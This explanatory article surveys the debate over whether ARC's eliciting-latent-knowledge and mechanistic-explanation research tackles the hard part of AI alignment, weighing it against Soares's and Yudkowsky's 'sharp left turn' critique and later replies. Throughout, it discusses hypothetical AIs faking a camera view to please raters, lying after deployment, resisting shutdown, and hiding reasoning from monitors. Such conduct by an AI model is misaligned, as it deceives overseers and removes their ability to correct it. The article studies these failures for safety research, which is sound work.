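# Whether eliciting latent knowledge and explaining neural networks avoids the hard part of alignment

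## Two research programs and the complaint against them

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what the people who run them want. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, pursues two connected alignment programs. The first, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is an attempt to get an AI to report what it has worked out about the world, including things its users cannot check. The second is a search for a mathematical explanation of why a neural network produces the outputs it does. Critics, chiefly Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think both programs make no progress on the hardest part of alignment, which they consider to be aiming a very capable AI at a target its builders chose and keeping it on that target when its abilities suddenly broaden.

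### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) work through one invented case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and ARC repeatedly returns to it in later writing. A vault holding a diamond has so many sensors and actuators that no person could operate them all against a skilled thief, so the owner leaves the job to an AI and watches through a camera.

The AI is built around a predictor, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and outputs what the camera will show next. The predictor is a neural network, a very large formula whose adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights. Engineers set these automatically using gradient descent. Each step computes the loss, a single number measuring how far the predictions are from what really happened, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. After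 an enormous number of steps, the network predicts well, but the procedure doesn't explain how it does so.

People then judge whether predicted videos look good. Another model learns to copy those judgments, and a search procedure goes through many action sequences and executes one whose predicted video scores well.

But people are judging videos, and the owner wants the diamond itself. A plan that stops the thief scores well, and so does one that ends with a photo of the diamond taped in front of the lens. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the problem, explains that the thief has not outwitted the AI, which may be perfectly able to stop him. Training rewarded good ratings, and helping the thief tape up the photo gets good ratings. An aligned vault AI would try to protect the diamond, while a misaligned one might try to produce a picture of it. The two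 behave alike as long as the picture can't be faked, but differently off distribution, meaning on inputs unlike those in the training data.

More cameras help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on them. A sophisticated enough plan may get around any number of sensors, and an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect himself against his own security system is in an unstable position anyway. They would rather use information the predictor already has. If it correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show, its computation must take the tampering into account somewhere. This is an example of latent knowledge, which is what a model's internal computation represents about the world but its outputs need not reveal. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a talk with the same title as the report, Christiano gives the simpler example of a video model that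 infers the positions and velocities of objects because this helps it predict the next frame. He also claims that getting at such knowledge "would go much of the way towards safely deploying powerful AI", and much of the later dispute is about that claim.

The knowledge may not be in a form anyone can read. A person thinks about the diamond in terms like "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The predictor might instead have an entry for every point in space, recording what occupies it. These are two ontologies, or sets of concepts for representing the same world. Translation is easy in this toy case, because a program can search the points for the diamond and check which human description fits. It could be very hard for an AI whose concepts have no human counterpart. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, calls this mapping between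 the AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty.

### Three tools and how ARC connects them

A reporter is a second output, or "head", that engineers attach to the predictor to answer questions. It shares the computation the predictor uses to work out what is going on, and engineers train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the right answer. They hope it will then answer truthfully about scenes that people cannot judge. If it does, the owner can ask whether the diamond will still be on the pedestal under each plan and reject the plan if the answer is no, even without understanding how the plan works. But training might produce a human simulator, which outputs what a human observer would believe, instead of a direct translator, which outputs what the model itself represents as true. Christiano and colleagues deliberately keep the questions modest, asking about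 cameras and diamonds rather than what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is lying.

An anomaly detector doesn't need the translation. Christiano set out the idea in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). The detector starts from trusted cases in which the diamond shows on camera because it is there. The picture holds steady from frame to frame in those cases because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, every pixel still looks as it should, but the old reason no longer accounts for the picture. The detector should flag the case, and nobody needs to know what the new reason is. Christiano hopes the same method would catch an AI that predicts accurately in training because it calculates that doing so will help it survive, then starts giving false answers after deployment.

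All of this needs a definition of "reason" that a computer can work with, and ARC's candidate is the heuristic explanation. This is a formal account of why a network with given weights produces a given pattern of outputs on given inputs. It is weaker than a proof and open to revision, because nobody expects to prove that a network with a detailed model of physics will keep a diamond in place from one moment to the next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also study how networks work internally, but ARC wants a mathematical notion of explanation so that software can find and use explanations automatically, whether or not a person could follow them. In the 2022 post, Christiano said that ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of explanation, and that a major purpose of the post was to motivate the search for one.

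The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) puts the pieces into one diagram. At the top stands intent alignment, an AI's trying to do what its operators want. Two subproblems feed into it. One is ELK. The other is "alignment robustness", which means that a system stays aligned off distribution, and the standard failure here is an AI that behaves well while it is being trained and stops when it detects that it has left the training environment. Heuristic explanations sit at the bottom and are supposed to serve both subproblems, by two routes:

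- Low probability estimation puts a number on the chance of a rare and disastrous output without first finding an input that causes it. Developers could then select models for which no explanation, even a hypothetical one, leads to catastrophe.
- Mechanism distinction tells apart outputs that look the same but arise in different ways. Anomaly detection is the version of it that ARC considered most promising in 2024.

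So everything in the diagram depends on explanation, which ARC had not yet managed to define. By 2024, ARC had also dropped most of the approaches in its 2021 ELK report.

The diagram from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a separate place near the top for staying aligned off distribution, which is close to what Soares worries about. ARC also approaches this problem pessimistically. It says on its website that it is unsatisfied with an algorithm if it can see any plausible story about how the algorithm eventually breaks down, and it accepts that this may make it miss methods that would exploit the structure of real networks. The critics therefore have to argue that the tools lower in the diagram would not achieve this generalization, since they can't fairly say ARC forgot about it.

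The Alignment Research Center's more recent *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) changes the emphasis again. In it, a researcher there, speaking for himself, describes a plan in which ARC would watch a network during training and note structure as it appears in the weights. ARC would use that structure to make a mechanistic estimate of something like the probability of catastrophic failure, then train the network to lower that estimate. A mechanistic estimate is a prediction of the network's behavior computed from the weights without running the network on many samples. Anomaly detection has become optional in this plan and is "mostly on the back burner" because nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

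The same researcher thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is something to align to, meaning a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are. This concedes little to the critics. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), holds that figuring out how to aim an AI at all is harder than figuring out where to aim it. ARC has neglected where to aim, but the dispute is about whether its tools would settle how.

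### What agent foundations research looks for

ARC takes a trained network and tries to explain why it behaves as it does. Researchers in agent foundations instead want a theory of agency, a mathematical account of what it is to have goals, beliefs and plans. The theory should apply to minds in general, whatever training or evolution produced them.

Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, sorts research proposals by whether they would address his hard problem if they succeeded on their own terms. He judges work of this kind fairly favorably. He credits Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, whom MIRI supported at least in part, with identifying confusing and poorly understood aspects of cognition, and thinks that resolving the confusion might somewhat improve our understanding of minds and optimization. In Soares's account, John Wentworth has a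 more specific proposal. Wentworth suspects that concepts share a common format, that this format is a fairly objective fact about the world, and that someone who mastered it could understand an AI's concepts and perhaps select the ones it should optimize for.

That is close to the translation problem in the vault, yet Soares welcomes it in Wentworth's work and dismisses it in ARC's. He wants a way of identifying an AI's concepts that survives a change in the AI's ontology. He thinks Wentworth is looking for one, but he expects ARC's reporter to lose track of the concepts when the ontology changes.

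Soares doubts that even the research he thinks is aimed at the right problem will succeed. He does not believe Wentworth's key hypothesis. In 2022 he guessed that, at the pace of the preceding decade, the work of Garrabrant, Kosoy and others like them would take a century to produce enough understanding of minds to align them, though he thought more people or a lucky early breakthrough could shorten that. The critics' theory of agency, like ARC's theory of explanation, was unfinished and mostly a hope.

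### The complaint, the reply and the dates

The complaint, in a form its authors could sign:

At some point an AI's abilities will start to work far outside its training conditions, but whatever made it behave well in training will not carry over. Soares calls this change the sharp left turn. The central task is to point the AI at a target its builders chose and keep it pointed there through the change. A tool that reads or explains the AI does not do this, and the tool is liable to fail just when the AI's thinking outgrows the concepts the tool can handle.

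And the reply, in a form ARC could sign:

Gradient descent already pushes a network toward whatever the loss measures, but developers lack a loss that measures how the network would behave in situations they cannot test. A good enough explanation of the network would supply one. Developers could use it to estimate the chance of a disaster in those situations, then train the network until the estimate is low. They would not need a theory of what it is to have a goal, because the estimate would rise if the network started trying to take over.

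The reply relies on gradient descent throughout. Soares suspects that an AI's most dangerous gains in capability may come from another source, just as people owe most of their technology to culture and very little to recent genetic changes. If he is right, training against a better loss may come too late.

The exchange has run for almost five years, with long gaps.

- December 14, 2021: ARC publishes the ELK report. Christiano and colleagues are optimistic that by the end of 2022 they will have made significant progress or will have a clear sense of why the problem is hard.
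- 2022: Soares publishes his two essays, the second on July 12. His case against ELK takes the form of an invented dialogue with an "Imaginary Ryan", after the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, because Christiano was on vacation the last time Soares tried to understand the proposal. Soares warns that he is probably misunderstanding the plans in important ways.
- November 25, 2022: Christiano's post on anomaly detection appears. It concedes that finding explanations, as opposed to defining them, seems quite difficult and may not be possible by this plan or any other.
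- 2025: David Matolcsi, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, criticizes the program from inside. He worked on it from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very skeptical, though he says he never fully understood how Christiano and Mark Xu saw the whole. One of his worries is that some facts a network has learned have no further explanation, and that once ARC admits this, it needs a principled place to stop explaining. ARC supported the project, and the Alignment Research Center points readers to the posts on its own site.
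- Late July or the first days of August 2026: Christiano returns to ARC as executive director. His announcement alludes to the break-in by an AI at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July of that year, and it was online by August 4.

Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, writes that the program attacks the core difficulties of alignment "head-on", which Soares had denied. He grants that readers should not find it obvious that success would solve the heart of the problem, but he hopes they will find it plausible. He is convinced that success would transform alignment. The plan is to find mechanistic explanations of how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will generalize, and use the predictions to define a better loss. This depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The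 second is that such explanations are not much harder to find than the phenomena themselves, which he gives less than even odds.

He regards ARC's work as a backup. He guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before such AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete. These are his own estimates, and he has just based a career decision on them. He also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within six to twelve months, or by the summer of 2027.

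## Why critics say that information about an AI does not aim it

Soares never set his objection out as a list of premises, but his two essays from 2022 contain the parts of one. They fit together roughly like this:

1. At some point an AI will begin to do very well in fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering and psychology, and this will make it a threat to the whole world.
2. By default, the good behavior that its developers trained into it will not carry over.
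3. A workable plan must therefore keep the AI aimed at a chosen target through the change, or aim it afterwards.
4. Knowing what the AI represents, or why it produced a given output, does neither. Someone still has to turn the knowledge into an AI that pursues the target.
5. Nobody knows how to do this.

Conclusion: a research program that supplies only such knowledge could succeed completely and leave the central problem unsolved.

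Soares calls a solution to this problem necessary but not sufficient, and he praises people who work on other problems. In the earlier essay, he dismisses provable safety guarantees as silly and is willing to call an AI safe if it has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Soares gives a reason to expect that an AI's good behavior won't carry over as its thinking improves. He thinks that many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, much as a few simple rules of arithmetic lie behind every fact about adding up bags of apples and sharing them out. Almost any task will push an AI toward these lessons. But accurate thinking is as useful for making paperclips as for curing diseases, so nothing pushes the AI's goal toward the developers' goal with comparable force. In his terms, good capabilities form an "attractor well",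 and what the AI optimizes for is a free parameter.

Soares adds that sliding into this well damages what the developers had already achieved. His invented company, OpenMind, successfully trains its systems to let certain characters remove them from video games and not to strip-mine in Minecraft. But an AI can do more toward almost any goal if it stays switched on, and he expects a system to stop accepting shutdown once it reasons well enough to act on this.

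Soares reports an objection that the researcher Vivek Hebbar raised in conversation, and warns that he may be summarizing it poorly. If developers had exactly the right objective to train on, every training step would teach the AI a little about what to pursue as well as how to pursue it, so they could keep training until it was both capable and aligned. Soares answers that this works only if all the AI's gains in ability come from the training. Once gains from elsewhere start to compound, he expects the AI to become more capable without becoming more aligned.

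The same answer also counts against ARC's plan to build a better loss from explanations. But if Hebbar is right, a good enough loss aims the AI, so information used to build that loss helps aim the AI.

### The diamond maximizer

Soares thinks aiming an AI is harder than choosing its target, partly because developers can postpone most of the choosing. Instead of defining goodness themselves, they could specify a process for working out what people value. Even that seems to him too ambitious for the first very powerful AIs. He would give them simple, limited goals that end the immediate danger, and leave the larger questions to a more reliable process afterwards. Developers can't postpone the aiming, because even a modest goal is no use if the AI pursues a different one.

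He and Yudkowsky have a standard test case for this: an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry that precisely takes great ability. If the AI copies strawberries when it could have done anything else, its builders can direct it. If it then stops, it is probably corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it and shut it down.

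The diamond maximizer is an easier version of the strawberry task, in which builders only have to make an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The AI never has to stop, so it needn't be corrigible, and "diamond" is a much simpler concept than "strawberry" or "identical at the level of cells". Nobody would want such an AI, since it would also turn the carbon in people's bodies into diamond. Soares uses the example because it isolates the ability to direct a powerful system toward something in the physical world.

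He thinks we have basically no idea how to build an AI that maximizes diamond. Developers could train an AI until it was pretty good at making diamond-like things in many environments, but he would expect it to do something else after the sharp left turn, much as humans invented birth control although evolution had selected them for reproducing. He would consider an AI that predictably kept maximizing diamond an enormous advance.

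ARC's vault also has a diamond in it, but ARC's predictor doesn't have to care about diamonds. If the reporter answers correctly about every plan the search finds, the owner can reject the bad ones and the system protects the diamond. In this setting, then, the owner can aim the machine with information. But Soares worries about an AI that has acquired its own goal and can pursue it without anyone approving a plan.

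His test also assumes that any method good enough for a complicated target would work for a simple one, which is plausible but could be false. For example, a method might rely at every stage on people's feedback about how well the AI is helping them, and offer no way to specify a purely physical goal. Researchers with such a method would fail the diamond test even though they had what they needed.

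### Truthfulness as a target

*Truthful AI*, a paper by Owen Cotton-Barratt and several colleagues, is about building AI systems that don't state falsehoods. Soares imagines Cotton-Barratt offering this as an alignment plan. Developers would train AIs to be truthful, then ask them whether they were plotting to deceive anyone and, if so, how to fix it. They would do this before the problems had grown. Like ARC's plan, this one is meant to make an AI safer by getting true answers out of it.

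Soares replies that truthfulness is itself a target. Developers would have to get it into the AI and keep it there as the AI's abilities broadened, which they can't yet do for diamond. Truthfulness is also harder to specify than diamond, which is just carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral lattice. A definition of truthfulness has to cover how the AI communicates with its operators and what is going on in their minds. It also has to settle which translations of the AI's foreign concepts into human ones count as manipulative, and what an honest speaker may leave out. Soares thinks people miss this because truth is so abstract that they forget it is also a physical phenomenon, far removed from the AI's raw inputs. Developers who did get a truthful AI would still have to make it corrigible.

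The plan would make progress on the problem Soares raises if truthfulness were more likely than other goals to survive a jump in abilities. Soares says he has heard Cotton-Barratt suggest this only when prompted. But Soares's own comparison is about which target is harder to define, and a network could still learn the harder-to-define target more reliably from examples.

Cotton-Barratt replied in a comment under Soares's essay that *Truthful AI* was never an attempt at the hard part of alignment. He and his coauthors thought that a social institution of truthful AI might make society better able to deal with hard challenges, and that the topic might attract talented people who wouldn't otherwise think about alignment. He was willing to be criticized for choosing not to work on the hard part, but he denied that he had missed the point. The hard part feels slippery to him, and he worries that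 if he worked on it directly too early, he would later judge the work irrelevant.

The alignment appendix's main author also replied that training an AI to be truthful is not by itself a plan for any central alignment problem. The appendix, this author said, offered no new method for making AIs truthful and was meant to claim only that the hard parts of truthfulness and of alignment are similar. The appendix itself is a little more hopeful. It says that truthfulness might solve alignment outright if it kept up with growing abilities, but that researchers should expect many of the same difficulties on the way.

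So the two sides disagree less than the imagined dialogue suggests. Soares says that an AI that predictably answered questions truthfully after the sharp left turn would be about as large an advance as the diamond maximizer, and neither side claims to know how to build such an AI. He is right that naming truthfulness as the goal doesn't supply a method. But if the hard parts are similar, solving them for truthfulness would teach people a great deal about aiming an AI at other things.

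### When knowledge would be enough

Soares does allow that reading an AI's mind could solve his problem. In a passage addressed to Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, he gives three conditions, all of which would have to hold:

- The tools keep working on fairly difficult concepts in an AI that has already been through the sharp left turn.
- The AI's architecture turns out to be especially easy to aim at a concept of the developers' choosing.
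- The tools give people such a deep understanding of this alien mind that they can use it to do the aiming.

He is skeptical of all three. Better reading tools would meet the condition about difficult concepts, but they can't guarantee a convenient architecture. Developers might be able to read an AI's goal clearly but not replace it, because it is too tangled up with everything else the AI does.

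ARC's plan might get around the condition on architecture. Gradient descent would determine which weights to change, so nobody would have to find the goal and rewrite it by hand. But the plan's explanations would still have to hold for concepts the network had not formed when training began.

Soares endorses interpretability research and wants more people to work on it. He expects it to act as a "force-multiplier" for some other plan that addresses the hard part. Rob Bensinger, who helped him write both essays, goes further. In an exchange about a different proposal, he calls interpretability the field's big bottleneck, and Soares says he likes the reply. These remarks suggest that both think information about an AI matters for alignment.

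Soares doubts natural abstractions, Wentworth's theory that concepts share a common format, but credits Wentworth with attacking the actual problem. Bensinger, reading a draft, asked why Wentworth's work counted when Eric Drexler's proposed language for intelligent machines did not. Soares answered that Drexler wants to divide AI into separate services and give them a language expressive enough to help people but too limited to be dangerous. If that worked, nobody would need to aim a more general AI. Wentworth's theory concerns a general AI whose capabilities have already snowballed.

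Identifying such an AI's concepts only provides information, but Soares calls it "step one" in the larger challenge of directing an AI's motivations at a particular concept. So he would count information as progress on aiming if it survives a change of ontology. His objection to ARC must then be that its information would not survive the change, or that ARC has no way to use it afterwards, and not simply that ARC studies what a network knows. He even thinks interpretability is slightly more likely to succeed wildly enough to aim one of the first very powerful AIs than natural abstractions are to do what Wentworth hopes, although he considers both very unlikely.

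### The 2025 version

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case, including the point about aiming, in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025 with an online supplement. *IABIED Book Review*, a long assessment of the book, identifies the core problem as nobody being able to aim a superintelligent AI at any goal, let alone at human values. Rutt discussed the book with Soares in *EP 327* of his podcast and lists "the problem of pointing minds" among the topics.

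The book's counterpart to the diamond maximizer is Mink, an invented chatbot trained to delight users and keep them paying. In training, Mink can do well only by pleasing real people. Once it is powerful enough to get whatever best satisfies the preferences it has ended up with, its ideal "conversation" might be a string of gibberish, and it would no longer need the users. The book attributes this to training being indirect. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) compares it to evolution, which favored people who liked sweet things because sugar contains energy. Those people went on to invent sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Developers likewise can only reward outward behavior and hope for the right drives behind it. Mink illustrates how an AI's aim could go wrong, but because Mink is invented, it is not evidence that this will happen.

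In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, a page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can yet read an AI's thoughts well. They are answering people in the industry, including a few heads of laboratories, who have told them that developers have full access to an AI's "brain" and so would surely notice if it planned to deceive them. Since late 2024, some models have written out part of their reasoning in words, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider these logs misleading and think an AI still has plenty of room to hide things. On another page, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they quote Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who did pioneering work on interpretability and who agreed in 2024 that we don't understand how neural networks work.

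Critics also argue that developers who caught an AI having a dangerous thought still wouldn't know how to make one that cares about good things. Nor could they just remove the part that thinks about deception. An AI whose preferences differ from its operators' would get more of what it prefers by subverting them, so any part of it that is good at spotting advantages is liable to spot this one too. Critics compare the problem to hallucination, in which a model confidently makes up an answer. Everyone can see it happening, but no engineer can remove the mechanism behind it. The comparison is fair for plans that involve cutting something out of a network, but it has less force against ARC's plan, which would leave the changes to gradient descent.

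Yudkowsky and Soares concede that alarms might help people find and repair design flaws if they designed AIs precisely, from a mature theory of intelligence. But they think modern developers grow AIs without any such theory, so reading an AI's thoughts would be a single step back toward the somewhat easier problem of aligning a mind that people understand.

In 2022, Soares's argument relied heavily on a sudden broadening of the AI's abilities. The supplement's case against relying on mind-reading is based instead on developers' ignorance of how the AI works and on the likelihood that training against an alarm will teach the AI to hide. It doesn't mention a sudden jump, so someone who expects abilities to grow smoothly still has to answer it.

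In 2022, Soares thought alignment was about as hard as other sciences that people have mastered, and that his field was failing mainly because hardly anyone was working on the central difficulty. He wanted many more attempts, including ones he expected to fail. By 2025, he and Yudkowsky saw no technical solution within reach and wanted humanity to back off from building such AI. They still call interpretability "helpful" in the supplement, but they no longer present more research as the solution.

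### Three charges that need different answers

In a footnote to the 2022 essay, Soares sorts the proposals he has discussed and puts ELK and *Truthful AI* in a group of nine or more, along with Drexler's services and a suggestion about "superbabies". He writes that all of these either assume away the key problems or hope to avoid facing them. Those are different complaints, and elsewhere Soares makes a milder one, that some tools are useful but incomplete.

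Drexler's proposal clearly addresses a different problem. If his separate services worked as planned, people could get what they needed without aiming a more general AI. Soares objects that somebody else would build the general AI first. Cotton-Barratt more or less accepts that he is working on a different problem. ARC is working on how to aim an AI if an estimate computed from one of its explanations can serve as part of the training loss. Otherwise, ARC could describe a network very well but would have no way to aim it.

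Stuart Armstrong's work on concept extrapolation is an example of solving only part of the problem. He and his colleagues train image classifiers to detect when their training labels have more than one possible meaning. Given a smiling face with the word "sad" written across it, such a classifier can prompt a person to choose which feature counts. Soares thinks it would be embarrassing not to try this, but it doesn't explain how to get a very powerful AI to optimize for any concept in the first place. The supplement's description of mind-reading as helpful but not a solution is the same kind of complaint. ARC can accept much of this, since its own diagram shows ELK beside a separate problem of keeping an AI aligned off distribution. The complaint is serious only if nearly all the difficulty lies in the part these methods leave unsolved.

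The charge of presupposing a solution is harsher, as Soares's account of a conversation with the researcher Evan Hubinger shows. As Soares recalls it, Hubinger wanted to find a training method that produces capable, aligned AIs, then make it public so that everyone would use it. Soares objects that this plan takes the solution for granted and adds further steps. He says much the same about truthful AI.

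Soares accuses ELK of something slightly different. He thinks it assumes that an AI gains most of its abilities slowly, through gradient descent, so that the sharp left turn never happens. Evidence about how AI develops can count for or against that assumption, whereas no observation could rescue a plan that is circular because it needs its own solution as an ingredient. He tells Hebbar something similar. He doesn't mind if Hebbar thinks the problem isn't real, and he would like to hear the reasons, but he won't count a denial of the problem as a proposal for solving it.

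## Whether capabilities jump while alignment stays behind

Soares's case against ARC depends on his forecast of a sharp left turn, since a better loss function helps only if training is still what shapes the AI. He says he is summarizing this belief "instead of arguing for it". The term covers several predictions, and some could come true without the others.

### What the forecast claims

In August 2022, four researchers at DeepMind pulled the predictions apart. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, list three main claims:

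- An AI's capabilities generalize far. It performs well in fields that nobody trained it for. The danger depends on this, because no developer is going to train an AI directly at disempowering humanity.
- Alignment methods that worked on earlier systems fail during the change, and people would need methods of a different kind.
- People can't prevent the change or align the AI while it happens. They may not notice in time, or they may notice and make too little progress.

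Capabilities in different fields might all broaden together, and they might do so in one abrupt step. The forecast does not depend on either claim, but both make it more alarming.

Krakovna and colleagues also suggest how capabilities could jump. An AI might start learning outside its weights, for instance by writing notes to itself, and improve faster than it could through gradient descent. An abrupt jump could also come from an overhang, in which many skills improve steadily but one missing skill holds them all back. For example, an AI that comes to understand its own situation, including how its developers train and deploy it, might suddenly be able to use everything else it knows. Or the ability might already be in the network but not appear until a prompt brings it out.

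Some of these possibilities are worse for ARC than others. An ability that a prompt brings out was already in the weights, so an explanation of the weights could in principle cover it, even if nobody had seen the behavior. Knowledge that accumulates in an AI's notes is harder to cover, because the weights stay the same while the inputs drift further from anything in training. ARC would need an estimate that covers inputs the AI has written for itself.

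One of the four later reviewed the post and called the sharp left turn a special case of a more widely shared worry. That worry depends on capabilities generalizing far and people failing to intervene, but not on the change being abrupt or simultaneous. It probably also depends on alignment methods failing in some weaker way, such as interpretability tools missing deceptive reasoning. The reviewer expected that most such failures would not come from methods being fundamentally inadequate for the jump. So someone can think that advanced AI is very dangerous and still reject the part of the forecast that Soares uses against ARC.

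### The evolution analogy

Soares's main evidence is what happened to humans. Natural selection favored apes for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well an animal spreads its genes through its own offspring and its relatives'. The apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they couldn't reason about genes. Their descendants can, but they didn't switch to eating and having sex for the sake of their genes. They still enjoy good food, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

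Meanwhile, human abilities increased sharply. Soares points out that people with machines far outperform every other animal in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, and that they reached the moon without generations of selection for better rocket engineers. He takes this as a case of capabilities generalizing while alignment did not.

Yudkowsky gave a more abstract version of this argument in 2022. When a network has a false belief, its predictions are wrong, the loss goes up, and gradient descent corrects the belief. A goal that fits the loss on every training case but diverges from it elsewhere causes no such error, so nothing in the world corrects it.

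Quintin Pope thinks human capabilities jumped for a specific reason that doesn't apply to AI. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, and the genes it passes on change very slowly over generations. Humans got around this by teaching their children. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) gives a rough estimate of the difference. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while the genes update once. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives as culture, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

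On this account, humans leapt ahead because evolution had been discarding nearly everything that brains learned. AI developers, by contrast, put most of their computing power into training one large network instead of spreading it over millions of short-lived ones. Researchers have tried putting a learner inside a learner, and Pope cites one such setup that spent 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner learner. Later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of that computation. He sees no billionfold waste that an AI could suddenly exploit.

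In an earlier essay, Pope makes a separate argument about values. Evolution selected human values only indirectly. It selected genes, the genes built a learning process and a reward system, and each person's values grew out of those and their experience. No early human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so none could value it, and selection can't favor a trait that nobody has. A developer training a language model is in a better position, because human values appear throughout the model's training text and gradient descent acts directly on the network that represents them.

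Pope thinks the way a single person learns is a closer comparison to AI training. Someone who grew up loving dogs would probably not wipe out dogs if given great power. But he concedes that people are misaligned with their own reward systems. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a family member. Their refusal shows a learner keeping values that differ from what its training rewarded, which is what Soares worries about.

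Pope's account of the leap has gaps too. A commenter under the essay noted that humans had at least two sharp turns. Culture may explain the first, when modern human behavior appeared, but farming societies later pulled far ahead of other people who already had culture. A reader of another copy of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* asked whether the analogy to evolution applies again now that recent models work through extremely long chains of thought before answering. Another reader replied that developers can train on the contents of a chain of thought, whereas evolution couldn't write an animal's experiences into its genes. But the same reader expected developers to give up this advantage, because human language is unlikely to be the best medium for every problem.

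People disagree about whether humans are a failure by evolution's standard. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, points out that intelligence made humans enormously more successful at reproducing. If intelligence regularly stopped serving reproductive fitness, he would expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that had died out. But humans have had birth control for only a short time and are still changing their environment, so the outcome is not yet known.

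I would put little weight on the analogy in either direction.

The comparison with human evolution shows that abilities can grow without aims staying aligned, but not how often this would happen in a system trained another way. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay against the comparison, grants that such broad analogies may have been reasonable in 2005. Since then, people have gained direct evidence of how trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs, and even poor evidence of that kind is better than an analogy to human evolution.

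### How much an AI learns by itself

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, also thinks evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he still expects something like a sharp left turn. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) replaces evolution with an imaginary engineer, Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to spread their genes. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and some sensible drives, such as a dislike of injury and a taste for sugar. She tests the design in Africa as it was then, finds that it works, and leaves.

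When Ev returns in 2025, people are taking Ozempic because they dislike the hunger drive she gave them. They satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Hardly anyone offers their life savings to become a sperm donor. The drives still work as she built them, but people have changed their surroundings so much that the drives now lead to behavior she never foresaw.

Byrnes thinks humans could do this because they can come up with ideas, judge which ones make sense, and keep building on the good ones. He says you could lock some mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, and they would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data or software to check their proofs. In his view, Pope explains how humans pass ideas along but leaves out the judging and building.

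An AI with all three abilities would keep putting itself in situations unlike its training. Its capabilities would carry over because it would keep getting feedback on whether its beliefs are true and its plans work, but it would get no such feedback on whether its goals are good.

Pope and another researcher, Beren Millidge, argue that alignment should generalize further than capabilities. People can usually judge an outcome even if they don't know how to bring it about. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against anyone making one. An AI that had learned this preference could apply it to plans far beyond its teachers' abilities.

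Byrnes thinks both sides have a point, and that they disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. If people stay involved as an AI makes discoveries, they can give feedback on each new option. If the AI works alone for a long time, its good motives have to survive repeated changes in its concepts. He leans toward pessimism about this, though he considers it neither fine by default nor doomed.

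Byrnes also admits that developers may have interpretability tools, which Ev lacked, and that she didn't check on her creations for 100,000 years. He says that supervising an AI while it runs "really changes the mental image". This matters for ARC, which is trying to build the kind of tool Ev lacked. But Byrnes doubts that testing before deployment could give much confidence, because nobody can predict what an AI will want after discoveries it hasn't made yet.

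In January 2025, Byrnes thought that no publicly available model had all three abilities to any significant degree. A model could notice a mistake during a conversation, but this didn't change what it permanently knew. He allowed that unreleased models might already be getting close to having all three. In a discussion under the essay, he also insisted that this kind of learning is separate from building bigger models or having AIs do AI research. People went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains as their ancestors of 100,000 years ago.

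If he is right, models' good behavior before the change doesn't establish how they will behave after it. A commenter answered that progress comes in steps, and that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, methods that work on one will probably work on the next. Soares concedes that his view has an "inconvenient property", since people who are skeptical now are liable to stay skeptical until it is too late. He could change his mind if AIs passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp turn, but he can't say in advance what those thresholds are. That makes his forecast hard to refute and hard to confirm early.

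### How suddenly capabilities have risen

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, while models without this training have improved by 6 points a year.

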